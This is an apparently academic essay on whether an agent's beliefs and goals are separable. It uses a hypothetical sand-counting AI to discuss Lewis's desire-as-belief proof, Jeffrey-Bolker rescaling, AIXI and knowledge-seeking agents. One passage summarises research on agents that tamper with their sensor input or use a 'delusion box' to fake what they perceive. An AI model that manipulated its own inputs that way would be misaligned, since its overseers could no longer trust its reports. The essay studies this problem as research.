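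Besires about kindness would not make the sand-counter impossible. It would be impossible only if no agent could represent the deep facts about its world without being drawn to them. Some students learn the second law of thermodynamics for an exam, apply it correctly and never think of it again, which is some evidence against this. They recognize the law, even if one could say that they don't really understand it.

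### Lewis's equation

In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis imagines that your department must choose between hiring Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. Your belief about what is good seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis, who defends Hume, replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You take pleasure in the thought of having Neiss as a colleague. You feel no such enthusiasm for hiring the best candidate, but you desire that too.

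The trouble with this reply is that a Humean can give it whenever someone seems to act on a belief alone. The Humean can add a cold desire to the explanation, and the opponent can say that this desire is just the belief about what is good. Lewis tried to break the deadlock by writing the opponent's view as an equation and testing it mathematically.

For this he needed a measure of how much an agent desires any proposition, including those it can't make true. He took one from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The *desirability* of a proposition A is

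V(A) = Σ P(w|A) × V(w)

where each w is a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, V(w) is how much the agent values that world, and P(w|A) is its credence in that world given A. One can think of V(A) as how welcome the news that A would be.

Suppose the sand-counter thinks that if a storm comes tonight, there is a 75 percent chance its machines will survive and count 8 million grains tomorrow, and a 25 percent chance they will be wrecked and count none. The desirability of a storm is 0.75 × 8 million + 0.25 × 0, or 6 million. If the sand-counter expects to count 10 million grains without a storm, a storm is bad news. The formula also applies to facts about ultimate structure. If the sand-counter expects to count the same number of grains whether or not the universe is infinite, the two propositions have the same desirability.

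Lewis's version of the opposing view, the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, is that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes that A is good. Writing A° for "A is good", this gives

V(A) = P(A°)

Credences run from 0 to 1, so desirabilities have to be on the same scale. The choice of scale is partly arbitrary, because several pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well. In this simple version, things are either good or not. Most importantly, A° is the same proposition for every rational agent, whatever the agent's credences.

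### The proof

Lewis's 1988 proof was complicated, and in 1996 he published a simpler one. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) sets out the simpler proof step by step. The proof assumes *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, under which an agent that learns E should set its new credence in any X equal to its old credence in X given E.

1. Suppose the agent learns A. This does not change the desirability of A, because every credence in Jeffrey's formula was already conditional on A. Conditioning on A a second time makes no difference.
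2. If the thesis is true, V(A) equals the agent's credence in A° both before and after it learns A. Before, this credence is P(A°), and after, it is P(A°|A). Since V(A) has not changed, P(A°|A) = P(A°). In other words, A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent.
3. The thesis is about all rational agents, so the independence must also survive anything else a rational agent might learn. But learning "A, or A is good" destroys it.

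To see why, let A be "Meane gets the job" and A° be "it would be good if Meane got the job". Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each and treat them as independent. A usually reliable colleague who has heard only part of a conversation then tells you that either Meane will get the job or it would be good if Meane did, and you believe her.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
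| Meane gets the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job has gone up from 1/2 to 2/3. But your credence that it would be good *given that Meane gets the job* is still 1/2, since the news did not rule out any world in which Meane gets it. For the same reason, the desirability of Meane's getting the job is still 1/2, whereas the thesis requires it to be 2/3.

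The gap can be much larger. If you start with a credence of 0.01 in A and an independent credence of 0.1 in A°, the same news raises your credence in A° to about 0.92 and leaves the desirability of A at 0.1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) therefore point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help to say that desire only roughly matches belief about the good. To keep the thesis, which Lewis thought should be rejected, a defender has to give up the Bayesian rule for learning, accept only trivial cases in which the agent has already ruled out some of the four possibilities, or find a mistake in the proof.

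Williams thinks the weakest point is the assumption that a rational agent could learn any proposition and change nothing else. It is not obvious to him that we can learn purely factual information without changing any of our views about what is good. The colleague's news is a strange thing to learn in isolation. Most people would ask how she knew, and the answer might change their opinion of Meane.

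### Replies to the proof

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponents could adopt causal decision theory. Jeffrey's formula counts an act as desirable if it is *evidence* of good outcomes, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two isolated players, each deciding whether to cooperate. One player's cooperation can be strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but it can't cause the other to cooperate. If we measure desire causally, learning A may change how desirable A is, and the first step of the proof fails.

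Williams replies that the proof can be repaired for two common versions of causal decision theory. One uses the agent's credences about which outcomes depend causally on which acts. If the agent is already certain of those causal facts, this version gives the same weights as Jeffrey's formula, so Lewis's proof applies again. A third version, which uses the agent's credence in what *would* happen if A were true, escapes the proof. Williams rejects it because of what it could recommend in a game with the devil. You flip a coin a great many times and go to hell if it always lands heads. Otherwise you get two sweets instead of the one you would get for not playing. Some theories of "would" imply that the coin would not land heads every time, in which case this version would give hell no weight and recommend playing.

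Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think his opponents can avoid it. The proof treats "A is good" as a fixed proposition, but some moral theories imply that its content depends on who is thinking it. On one old theory, "A is good" means "I approve of A". As your credences and desires change, so does the proposition those words express, and it could change in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy a victory for an anti-Humean to celebrate, but Hájek and Pettit answer that it still counts as one.

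If "good" means "what I approve of", however, the sand-counter is still possible. It could correctly believe that counting sand is good, and its desires could match its beliefs about goodness perfectly. Hájek and Pettit describe another possibility that matters more here, in which goodness is the same for everyone but the *right* act is the one that does best by the agent's own credences. An agent that desired acts to the degree that it believed them right in this sense could not simply substitute sand for the good.

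A different objection is that desirability does change when an agent learns A. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, note that Jeffrey gave tautologies, which are bound to be true, a constant neutral desirability. Learning a tautology is no news, and neither is learning something you already believe. If the sand-counter, again, thinks a storm has a 50 percent chance, it expects 8 million grains overall, so news of a storm is 2 million grains worse than no news. Once it is certain of the storm, the same news is neutral. On this scale, the first step of Lewis's proof is false.

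Much of this disagreement seems to be about how to set the scale. The sand-counter still prefers a world without storms to one with them, and Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the ranking of worlds need not change. They also give a simpler reason to reject Lewis's equation. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat, and you are 95 percent sure that it would be good to save Ann. By the equation, the desirability of saving her is 0.95. Saving both should be about twice as desirable, but the equation sets desirability equal to a credence, which can't be greater than 1. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any given one could be no higher than one in six. The example also counts against the causal version of the thesis, and against Hájek and Pettit's version if goodness does not come in degrees.

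### Other ways for beliefs to fix desires

The philosopher John Broome proposed an equation that avoids these problems. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome argues that a rational agent desires a thing to a degree equal to its *expected* goodness:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

If saving Ann would make the world better by one unit and saving both friends would make it better by two, saving both is twice as desirable. Learning "A, or A is good" is not a problem for Broome, because the credences in his equation are conditional on A, and this news does not change them.

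Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept the equation. It doesn't settle their disagreement about what ultimately makes a world good. The equation is true of the sand-counter if "goodness" means the number of grains counted. If "goodness" means something objective, the equation implies that the sand-counter is either irrational or mistaken about what is good.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reaches a similar equation from Lewis's own premises. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It would trivially be good if a good state of affairs obtained, so if desire is belief, the desirability of H is 1 and that of not-H is 0. Campbell argues that V(A) = P(H|A) follows, and that "A is good" must therefore have been a disguised conditional from the start, always independent of A. He concludes that Lewis's proof begs the question.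 But Lewis had argued in earlier work that no single fixed proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability of this kind. Campbell acknowledges this, but replies that it would be a different argument against the thesis and that the earlier results are controversial. If those earlier results are correct, Campbell's defense of Lewis's equation against this proof makes the equation vulnerable to them.

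In his 1996 paper, Lewis considers a view with an equation of the same form, V(A) = P(G|A), where G is roughly the proposition that something objectively good happens. Campbell notes that G is meant to be the same for every rational agent, and that Lewis called this view relatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. The view is a much bigger problem for the sand-counter than the thesis Lewis did refute, because if it is true, rational agents with the same beliefs must have the same desires, and an agent with accurate beliefs about G would want G and not sand. Lewis's theorem rules out equating the desire for A with the credence in one fixed proposition, "A is good", but it does not show that desires are independent of beliefs about the good.

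Even a true equation of this kind would not show that belief and desire are the same state. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it would be a requirement of *rationality*, and Smith allows that a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. An agent that violates the requirement could still exist. The sand-counter only has to be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and these equations don't imply that an agent that violated them would be worse at forecasting the tides.

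The equations also concern beliefs about what is good, whereas the sand-counter's deep knowledge is about physics, code and proof. The model in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2008) makes this difference clear. As Bradley and Stefánsson describe it, each possibility in the model combines a full set of physical facts with a full set of facts about what is good. An agent could be certain of all the physical facts and still be undecided about what is good. Its beliefs about goodness might then determine what it wanted, but its knowledge of physics alone would not.

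## Whether an agent's probabilities and utilities can be told apart

Lewis and his critics disagreed about whether a belief can fix a desire, but both sides assumed that an agent has definite degrees of belief and desire. Expected utility theory seems to support that assumption, since its formula can combine any credences with any utility function. For example, the sand-counter could keep all its beliefs about the tides and want paperclips instead.

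Heylighen objects that classical decision theory merely assumes this separation by treating the variables for an agent's knowledge as independent of the variables for its preferences. He is right that it is an assumption, but it could still be true. One way to test it is to fully specify a very intelligent agent, change what it wants, and see whether anything else has to change.

### AIXI with a different goal

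AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer that Armstrong used to defend orthogonality, is an agent of this kind. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, explains how he built it. Decision theory already tells an agent what to do if it knows the true probabilities of what will happen. AIXI does not know them, so Hutter gives it a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate. The mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, as Epicurus advised, and gives more weight to simple ones, as Ockham did. Hutter's formula for the action AIXI takes at step t is

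aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each a is an action, each e is what AIXI perceives after it, including a reward r, and m is the last step of AIXI's life. The formula sums over every possible sequence of future perceptions, assuming AIXI will choose the best action at each later step, and "arg max" means choosing the action that does best overall. In the final sum, q ranges over the programs that would produce AIXI's past perceptions and the imagined future ones, given its actions. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program that is two bits longer gets a quarter of the weight.

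AIXI's utilities appear only inside the square brackets, and its probabilities only in the final sum. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions, and keep the same kind of mixture for prediction. They prove that a best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have almost no effect on its value.

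They give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. The number of grains the sand-counter *ever* counts is not a continuous function either, because at any moment it might still go on to count all the rest. Changing its goal slightly, to the number it counts by some deadline, makes it continuous.

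With this goal, AIXI counts sand but predicts as well as before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes its method of prediction as the most data-efficient there is, on average over all computable environments. It also presents a measure of intelligence based on the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments and tasks, and AIXI scores highest on it. A sand-counting AIXI would ignore those rewards and score badly, even though it would predict just as well. So that measure, unlike Bostrom's definition, does not separate intelligence from goals.

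AIXI does not prove that anyone could build such an agent, because it needs unlimited computation and cannot represent itself as part of its world. Its goal, like AIXI-tl's, is also about sensor readings rather than sand. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen starts from the problem that the standard version would therefore tamper with its own input if it could. Ring and Orseau study the same problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving agents a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite what they perceive. They argue that an agent whose goal depends only on its observations would use the box once it was confident enough that the box existed. A sand-counter of this sort would show itself pictures of numbered grains, even if it knew the pictures were false.

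### An agent that wants only to find out

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed an agent with nearly the opposite goal. AIXI depends on a teacher to define its rewards, while the agent that Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed has the sole aim of exploring its world completely. In the version that Ring and Orseau discuss, its utility for a history h is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

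where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the programs consistent with that history. The agent gains utility by ruling out hypotheses. Suppose four programs remain, each with a weight of 0.1, and they agree about what is on the beach but disagree about what is in a cave. Looking at the beach leaves the agent's utility at −0.4. Looking in the cave eliminates three programs and raises it to −0.1, so the agent goes to the cave, while a sand-counter with the same beliefs goes to the beach.

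Ring and Orseau use one formula for a knowledge-seeker, a reward-seeker, a goal-seeker and an agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly. The four differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. If a knowledge-seeker and a sand-counter had the same prior and the same history, they would give the same credence to every hypothesis about the world. In practice, the knowledge-seeker would spend its time in caves while the sand-counter stayed on beaches, and so they would learn different things. In this model, then, an agent's goal affects what evidence it gets, but not what it concludes from given evidence.

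The knowledge-seeker also shows that utilities can depend on credences. Its utility function is defined in terms of its prior, so changing the prior changes what the agent wants. A theory that lets us combine any credences with any utilities still allows an agent like this, whose wants we cannot specify without first specifying what it believes.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy, or unpredictable input, from agents that seek information. In a world with real randomness, an entropy-seeker might watch static on a screen forever, because it can never predict the next dot. An information-seeker is instead rewarded for information gain, which *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, defines as the difference in entropy between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Static soon stops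 changing those beliefs, so it stops earning reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) shows that such an agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the delusion box. The prediction-seeker would use the box to feed itself an easily predictable sequence, but the knowledge-seeker would learn nothing from a sequence it had programmed itself. Orseau explains in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked.

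This agent values learning the structure of its world for its own sake, but not contemplating what it already knows. Comparing it with the sand-counter gives us good reason to think that an agent's probabilities and utilities can be told apart. Both agents can use the same method of prediction, even though one wants to know everything about its world and the other wants to know only what helps it count.

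### The same preferences with different numbers

We can see where AIXI's beliefs end and its goals begin because Hutter wrote them in different parts of a formula. Without a formula, we would have to work out what an agent believes and wants from its preferences, and these may not settle the matter. Richard Jeffrey, whose measure of desirability Lewis used, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found that many different pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent exactly the same preferences. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

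P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the agent's preferences in the same order.
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that the agent considers possible, which keeps its credences positive.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a tautology, which makes the new credences add up to 1.

Suppose the sand-counter thinks calm, breezy and stormy weather are equally likely tomorrow. Let V be the number of grains it expects to count in each kind of weather, in millions above or below average, with V = −1 for a storm. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the credence in a storm becomes 1/3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/6, and the desirability of a storm becomes −1/0.5 = −2.

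| Weather | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Breezy | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Stormy | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

On the second description, the sand-counter thinks a storm is half as likely and twice as bad. The three kinds of weather are still ranked in the same order, but we also need to check mixed options, such as the news that tomorrow will be either calm or stormy. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the desirability of such an option under Jeffrey's formula is the average of its parts' desirabilities, weighted by how likely each part is if one of them is true.

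On the first description, "calm or stormy" is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, the same as a breeze. On the second, calm is three times as likely as a storm, so "calm or stormy" is worth 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0, again the same as a breeze. "Calm or breezy" is worth 1/2 on the first description and 2/5 on the second, so it ranks between calm and breezy on both.

This works because probability, P, and the product of probability and desirability, P × V, both add up when we join incompatible propositions with "or". The transformation replaces each with a weighted sum of the two. These sums add up in the same way, so Jeffrey's averaging rule still holds.

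The AI researcher Abram Demski, building on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and Vladimir Nesov, draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its desirability. A steeper upward slope means a more desirable event. We combine two incompatible events by putting their arrows end to end. Rotating all the arrows by the same small angle changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not which events the agent prefers.

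In Demski's example, an agent can go left or right and gives equal credence to two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The agent should go left, because more is at stake in Left World. Suppose it first regards its choice of path as unrelated to which world it is in. After a counterclockwise turn of 30 degrees, its credence in Left World, given that it goes left, drops from a half to about a quarter. Oddly, it now seems to treat its own choice as evidence about the world, but it still goes left. Demski concludes that neither probability nor utility means much without the other, and that a probability may partly measure how much an agent cares about a possible world.

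### How far the ambiguity goes

The two descriptions of the sand-counter differ on the value of a gamble that brings calm weather if a fair coin lands heads and a storm if it lands tails. On the first description the gamble is worth 0, the same as a breeze. On the second it is worth −2/3, so the sand-counter should prefer the breeze. But this preference isn't available in Jeffrey's theory, where an agent ranks only propositions about the world as it takes the world to be, and coins don't control the weather. The standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern does include it, because that theory takes the probabilities as given and requires preferences among all gambles.

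The ambiguity also requires a limit on how good or how bad things can get. If some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, then cV + d can stay positive for all of them only if c = 0, which leaves the credences unchanged, so they are unique. But Boracay has a finite number of grains, so the sand-counter's utilities are bounded and the ambiguity remains. In the weather example, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the sand-counter's credence in a storm could be anything between 0 and 2/3.

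There is a better reply for the deep facts. If the sand-counter expects the same count whether or not space is infinite, news that space is infinite is as desirable to it as a tautology, so cV + d = 1 and its credence that space is infinite is the same on every description. Its indifference is also the same on every description, because the transformation keeps equally desirable outcomes equally desirable. So we can say how likely the sand-counter thinks an infinite universe is, and that it is indifferent to whether the universe is infinite, even if we can't say exactly how likely it thinks a storm is.

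Every permitted transformation leaves the agent's preferences in the same order, so our ability to trade goals against beliefs doesn't show that goals are not real. No such transformation can turn the sand-counter into a knowledge-seeker, because the two agents rank the beach and the cave differently. One could become the other only by changing its preferences, and Jeffrey's framework can describe such changes too. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the framework to agents that refine their values, and prove a theorem about values that parallels the theorem that information is worth having.

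### When a consequence is worth more in some states

A weakness of the reply about infinite space is that it relies on the sand-counter's preferences between propositions the sand-counter cannot affect. Demski admits that requiring an agent to have preferences between any two events may be a little absurd, and nobody could watch the sand-counter choose between a finite and an infinite universe. If our only evidence is its choices among acts, the ambiguity gets worse.

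The statistician Leonard Savage developed the best-known theory of such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* contrasts this theory, in which states have probabilities and consequences have utilities, with Jeffrey's, in which possible worlds have both. Savage proved that exactly one probability function fits the choices of an agent who satisfies his axioms, provided that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

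Umbrellas seem to break this condition, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. We could repair the theory by treating "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the sun" as different consequences. But Savage's theory includes acts that produce the same consequence in every state, and no act can produce an umbrella in the rain on a sunny day.

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a deeper problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still leave open which consequences have a constant utility. In a simplified version of their two-currency example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. A trader will pay the same small price for a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case as for one that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility to her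 in both cases, she thinks them equally likely. But if a *yen* has the same utility in both cases, a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the second, so she must think the second case half as likely as the first, with credences of 2/3 and 1/3. Her choices don't determine which currency has the constant utility.

This ambiguity extends to an agent's beliefs about deep facts, such as whether space is infinite. Suppose somebody makes the sand-counter two offers, one to count a million extra grains if space is infinite and the other to count a million if it is finite, and the sand-counter finds them equally good. It may have a credence of 0.5 in each possibility and value a counted grain equally in both. Or it may be 90 percent confident that space is infinite and value a grain only one ninth as much if it is. Measured by the value of a grain in finite space, the first offer is then worth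 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 million grains and the second is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 million. The size of the universe matters to this second agent, because it values the same sand less if space is infinite, but its choices could still exactly match those of an ordinary sand-counter.

AIXI has Savage's assumption built in, because Wyeth and Hutter's utility function depends on the agent's history and not on which program q produced it. If utility could also depend on q, we could double a program's weight, halve its utilities, and get the same actions. So the formula shows that we can design an agent with separate credences and utilities, but not that we could recover them from its actions.

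This kind of rescaling can't turn certainty into doubt, because a probability of zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero. The ambiguity therefore matters most while the sand-counter is unsure about its world. Once it is certain that space is infinite, every description gives it the same credence, but we still can't infer from its choices how much it would have valued the same sand in a finite universe.

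### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

So far, we have assumed that the sand-counter maximizes expected utility. Without that assumption, we can infer even less from its behavior about what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behavior into a *reward function*, which specifies what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases. They show that any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner.

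The proof is trivial. For any behavior, there is a planner that produces it no matter what reward function it receives. One might expect Occam's razor to exclude such strange planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it makes things worse. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them. Applied to the sand-counter, three of the simplest explanations would be:

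- It wants nothing, and its planner makes it count sand regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, for its own sake, and chooses greedily.
- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always chooses the action it likes least.

Our first explanation, that the sand-counter wants a large count and plans well, may take more words than these. The opposite explanation, that it hates counting and always picks the worst plan for its goals, is about as complex. For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann think the reasonable explanation is much more complicated than the strange ones, because it must specify exactly how biased people are. They mention the anchoring effect, in which irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for things. The effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

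The explanation that the sand-counter wants nothing bears on question 2, whether an intelligence could have no final values. If such an agent were possible, it could behave exactly like the sand-counter, so we could not identify it by what it did.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". To infer what an agent wants from what it does, we need what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They note that people often agree about each other's motives, and infer that people must share such assumptions. We make one when we suppose that a good forecaster believes its forecasts. If storms come one day in three, one description of the sand-counter in the weather example makes it an accurate forecaster, and the other makes it an inaccurate one with a stronger dislike of storms. Choosing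 the first description seems sensible, but it means attributing credences to the agent partly because they make it look intelligent.

### Looking inside

All of these results are about what we can infer from an agent's preferences or behavior. They do not rule out other evidence, such as how the agent works inside. Suppose we look inside the sand-counter and find a model of the world in one part of its memory and the name of an island in another. If we alter the tide table in the model, it changes its forecasts and sends its machines elsewhere. If we replace the island's name with another, it sends its machines to the new island, but its forecasts for Boracay stay the same. This is good evidence that it has separate beliefs and goals, no matter how many other combinations of probabilities and utilities would produce the same choices.

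We can use the same method on the alternative descriptions. An agent that valued a grain one ninth as much in an infinite universe would need some mechanism that reduced a grain's value whenever its model of the world represented space as infinite. If we look and find no such mechanism, we have a reason to say that the agent doesn't care about the size of the universe. A skeptic could reply that we are still assuming that the right description is the one that matches the agent's parts. That's true, but we make the same assumption when we say that a car has separate brakes and steering.

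An agent need not have such parts. Suppose a simpler machine learned by trial and error that going to the flats was worth 5 million and going to the dunes 6 million, and stored only those two numbers. The 5 million could come from a credence of 0.5 that the flats are dry and 10 million grains if they are, or from a credence of 0.25 and 20 million grains. We couldn't tell which by inspecting the machine, because it never stored a credence or a utility separately. It would choose well between the flats and the dunes as long as conditions stayed the same. But it would not recognize the tide, because it would have no representation of the tide to use in inference.

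## Whether an intelligence needs values in order to understand anything

The sand-counter studies the tides because they affect its count, and it ignores the colors of the fishing boats because they don't. An agent with no final goals could not sort facts this way. Question 2 was whether such an agent could still recognize the structure of its world. Bostrom's thesis does not answer this question, because it is about agents with goals. Some philosophers and scientists think the agent could not, because a mind to which nothing mattered could not tell which facts to think about. Others think it could, and a group of computer scientists is trying to design such a mind.

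### The frame problem

The case for "no" often starts from a technical puzzle that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose a robot has one rule that painting a box changes its color and another that moving a box changes its position. If somebody paints the box blue and then moves it to the garden, the robot cannot deduce that the box is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a box changes its color. Programmers can add a rule that moving leaves color unchanged, but they will need almost one such rule for every pairing of an action with a property. For 100 actions and 200 properties, they will need nearly 20,000 rules to specify what each action leaves unchanged.

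According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this puzzle. Philosophers use the name *frame problem* for a broader problem. A thinker has an enormous number of beliefs, and almost any of them might be relevant to what it is doing. The problem is how it finds the few that are relevant without examining all the rest.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. Each must rescue its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. The next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third, R2D1,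 can label implications as irrelevant and ignore them. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of them, when the bomb goes off.

Dennett thinks people face the same problem. Someone making a midnight snack relies on the facts that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, but never stops to consider either. Brains somehow rely on such facts without considering them, and Dennett credits AI researchers with discovering how hard this is to explain.

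All three robots have a clear goal, though. R2D1 fails because it has no quick way to find out what bears on saving its battery, and wanting the battery more would not have helped. So a goal is not enough to solve the frame problem, but it does determine what would count as relevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. What matters is that it can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, or the patch of shelf where the cup stood if its job is to clean the cupboard. Information is always relevant to something, and a mind without goals may seem to have nothing for it to be relevant to.

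However, a question can determine what is relevant just as a goal can. If the question is whether the ferry to Boracay will sail at ten, the wind is relevant and the ferry's color isn't, even to someone who doesn't care whether it sails. The difficulty is explaining where a mind without goals would get its questions.

### Machines that don't care

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s on, thought no set of rules could determine what is relevant, because a program would have to identify its situation before it could select the relevant features. But it could identify the situation only from features it had already selected as relevant, which would require identifying a broader situation, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, purposes and culture already make some things stand out, as bread does to a hungry person.

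Michael Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behavior. If Dreyfus was right, the sand-counter would need a practical skill in handling situations as well as an accurate picture of physics. It is less clear that the skill must include caring. Dreyfus admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that a brain classifies situations by settling into patterns left by past experience, and training can leave patterns in an artificial network too. But Dreyfus also wanted things to matter to a machine as they matter to us, which he thought would require something like a human body, with its needs and pains. Yet someone can grasp the laws of physics without things mattering to them in a human way.

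The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar complaint in 1979: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was writing about language, and argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can really read. This may well be true of novels, but it is less plausible for texts such as tide tables, which don't deal with those subjects.

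In later essays, collected in *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland argued that every thinker has to care about getting things right. To have a thought about an object, he held, one must be committed to standards that the object might violate, and refuse to tolerate violations. Someone who didn't mind when a rook moved diagonally would not be playing chess. The argument also covers tide tables, because someone who didn't mind when two readings of the same tide disagreed would not be measuring the tide.

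Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, trace caring back to the origin of life. The philosopher Evan Thompson, building on the biologist Francisco Varela's work, discusses bacteria that swim toward sugar. Sugar would exist without bacteria, but it is food only for a creature whose metabolism can use it. The bacterium's need to maintain itself makes some parts of its surroundings good for it and others bad. Enactivists conclude that a world can have meaning only for a being that can be made worse off.

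This is a convincing account of how sugar comes to matter to a bacterium, but a weaker reason to think that nothing can represent sugar without needing it. A chemist can measure sugars she will never eat. An enactivist can reply that the chemist is alive, and that her instruments' readings mean something only because living people read them. By the same reasoning, the sand-counter's tide table would be about the tides only for the people who built it. But the sand-counter revises its table when its cameras show water on the flats, and uses the table to send its machines elsewhere. Studying bacteria can't settle whether that is enough for the table to be about the tides, because the answer depends on what makes anything a representation.

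### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients provide some evidence about what happens when someone who already knows a great deal comes to care less. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a man he calls Elliot, who had lost frontal lobe tissue to a brain tumor and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and moral reasoning, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages, and he seemed to feel very little about it. In the laboratory he could list many ways of handling a social problem and predict their consequences, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

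Another of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. Much like R2D1, he kept working through considerations without reaching a decision. When Damasio finally picked a date for him, he agreed at once.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested such patients with a card game in 1994. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but after occasional penalties, players lost a net $250 for every ten cards they drew from the $100 decks and gained $250 for every ten from the $50 decks. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. The patients kept returning to the $100 decks, and in a later experiment some did so even after they could explain which decks were bad. Damasio's theory is that feelings mark options as good or bad before a person starts deliberating, which leaves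 only a few to think about.

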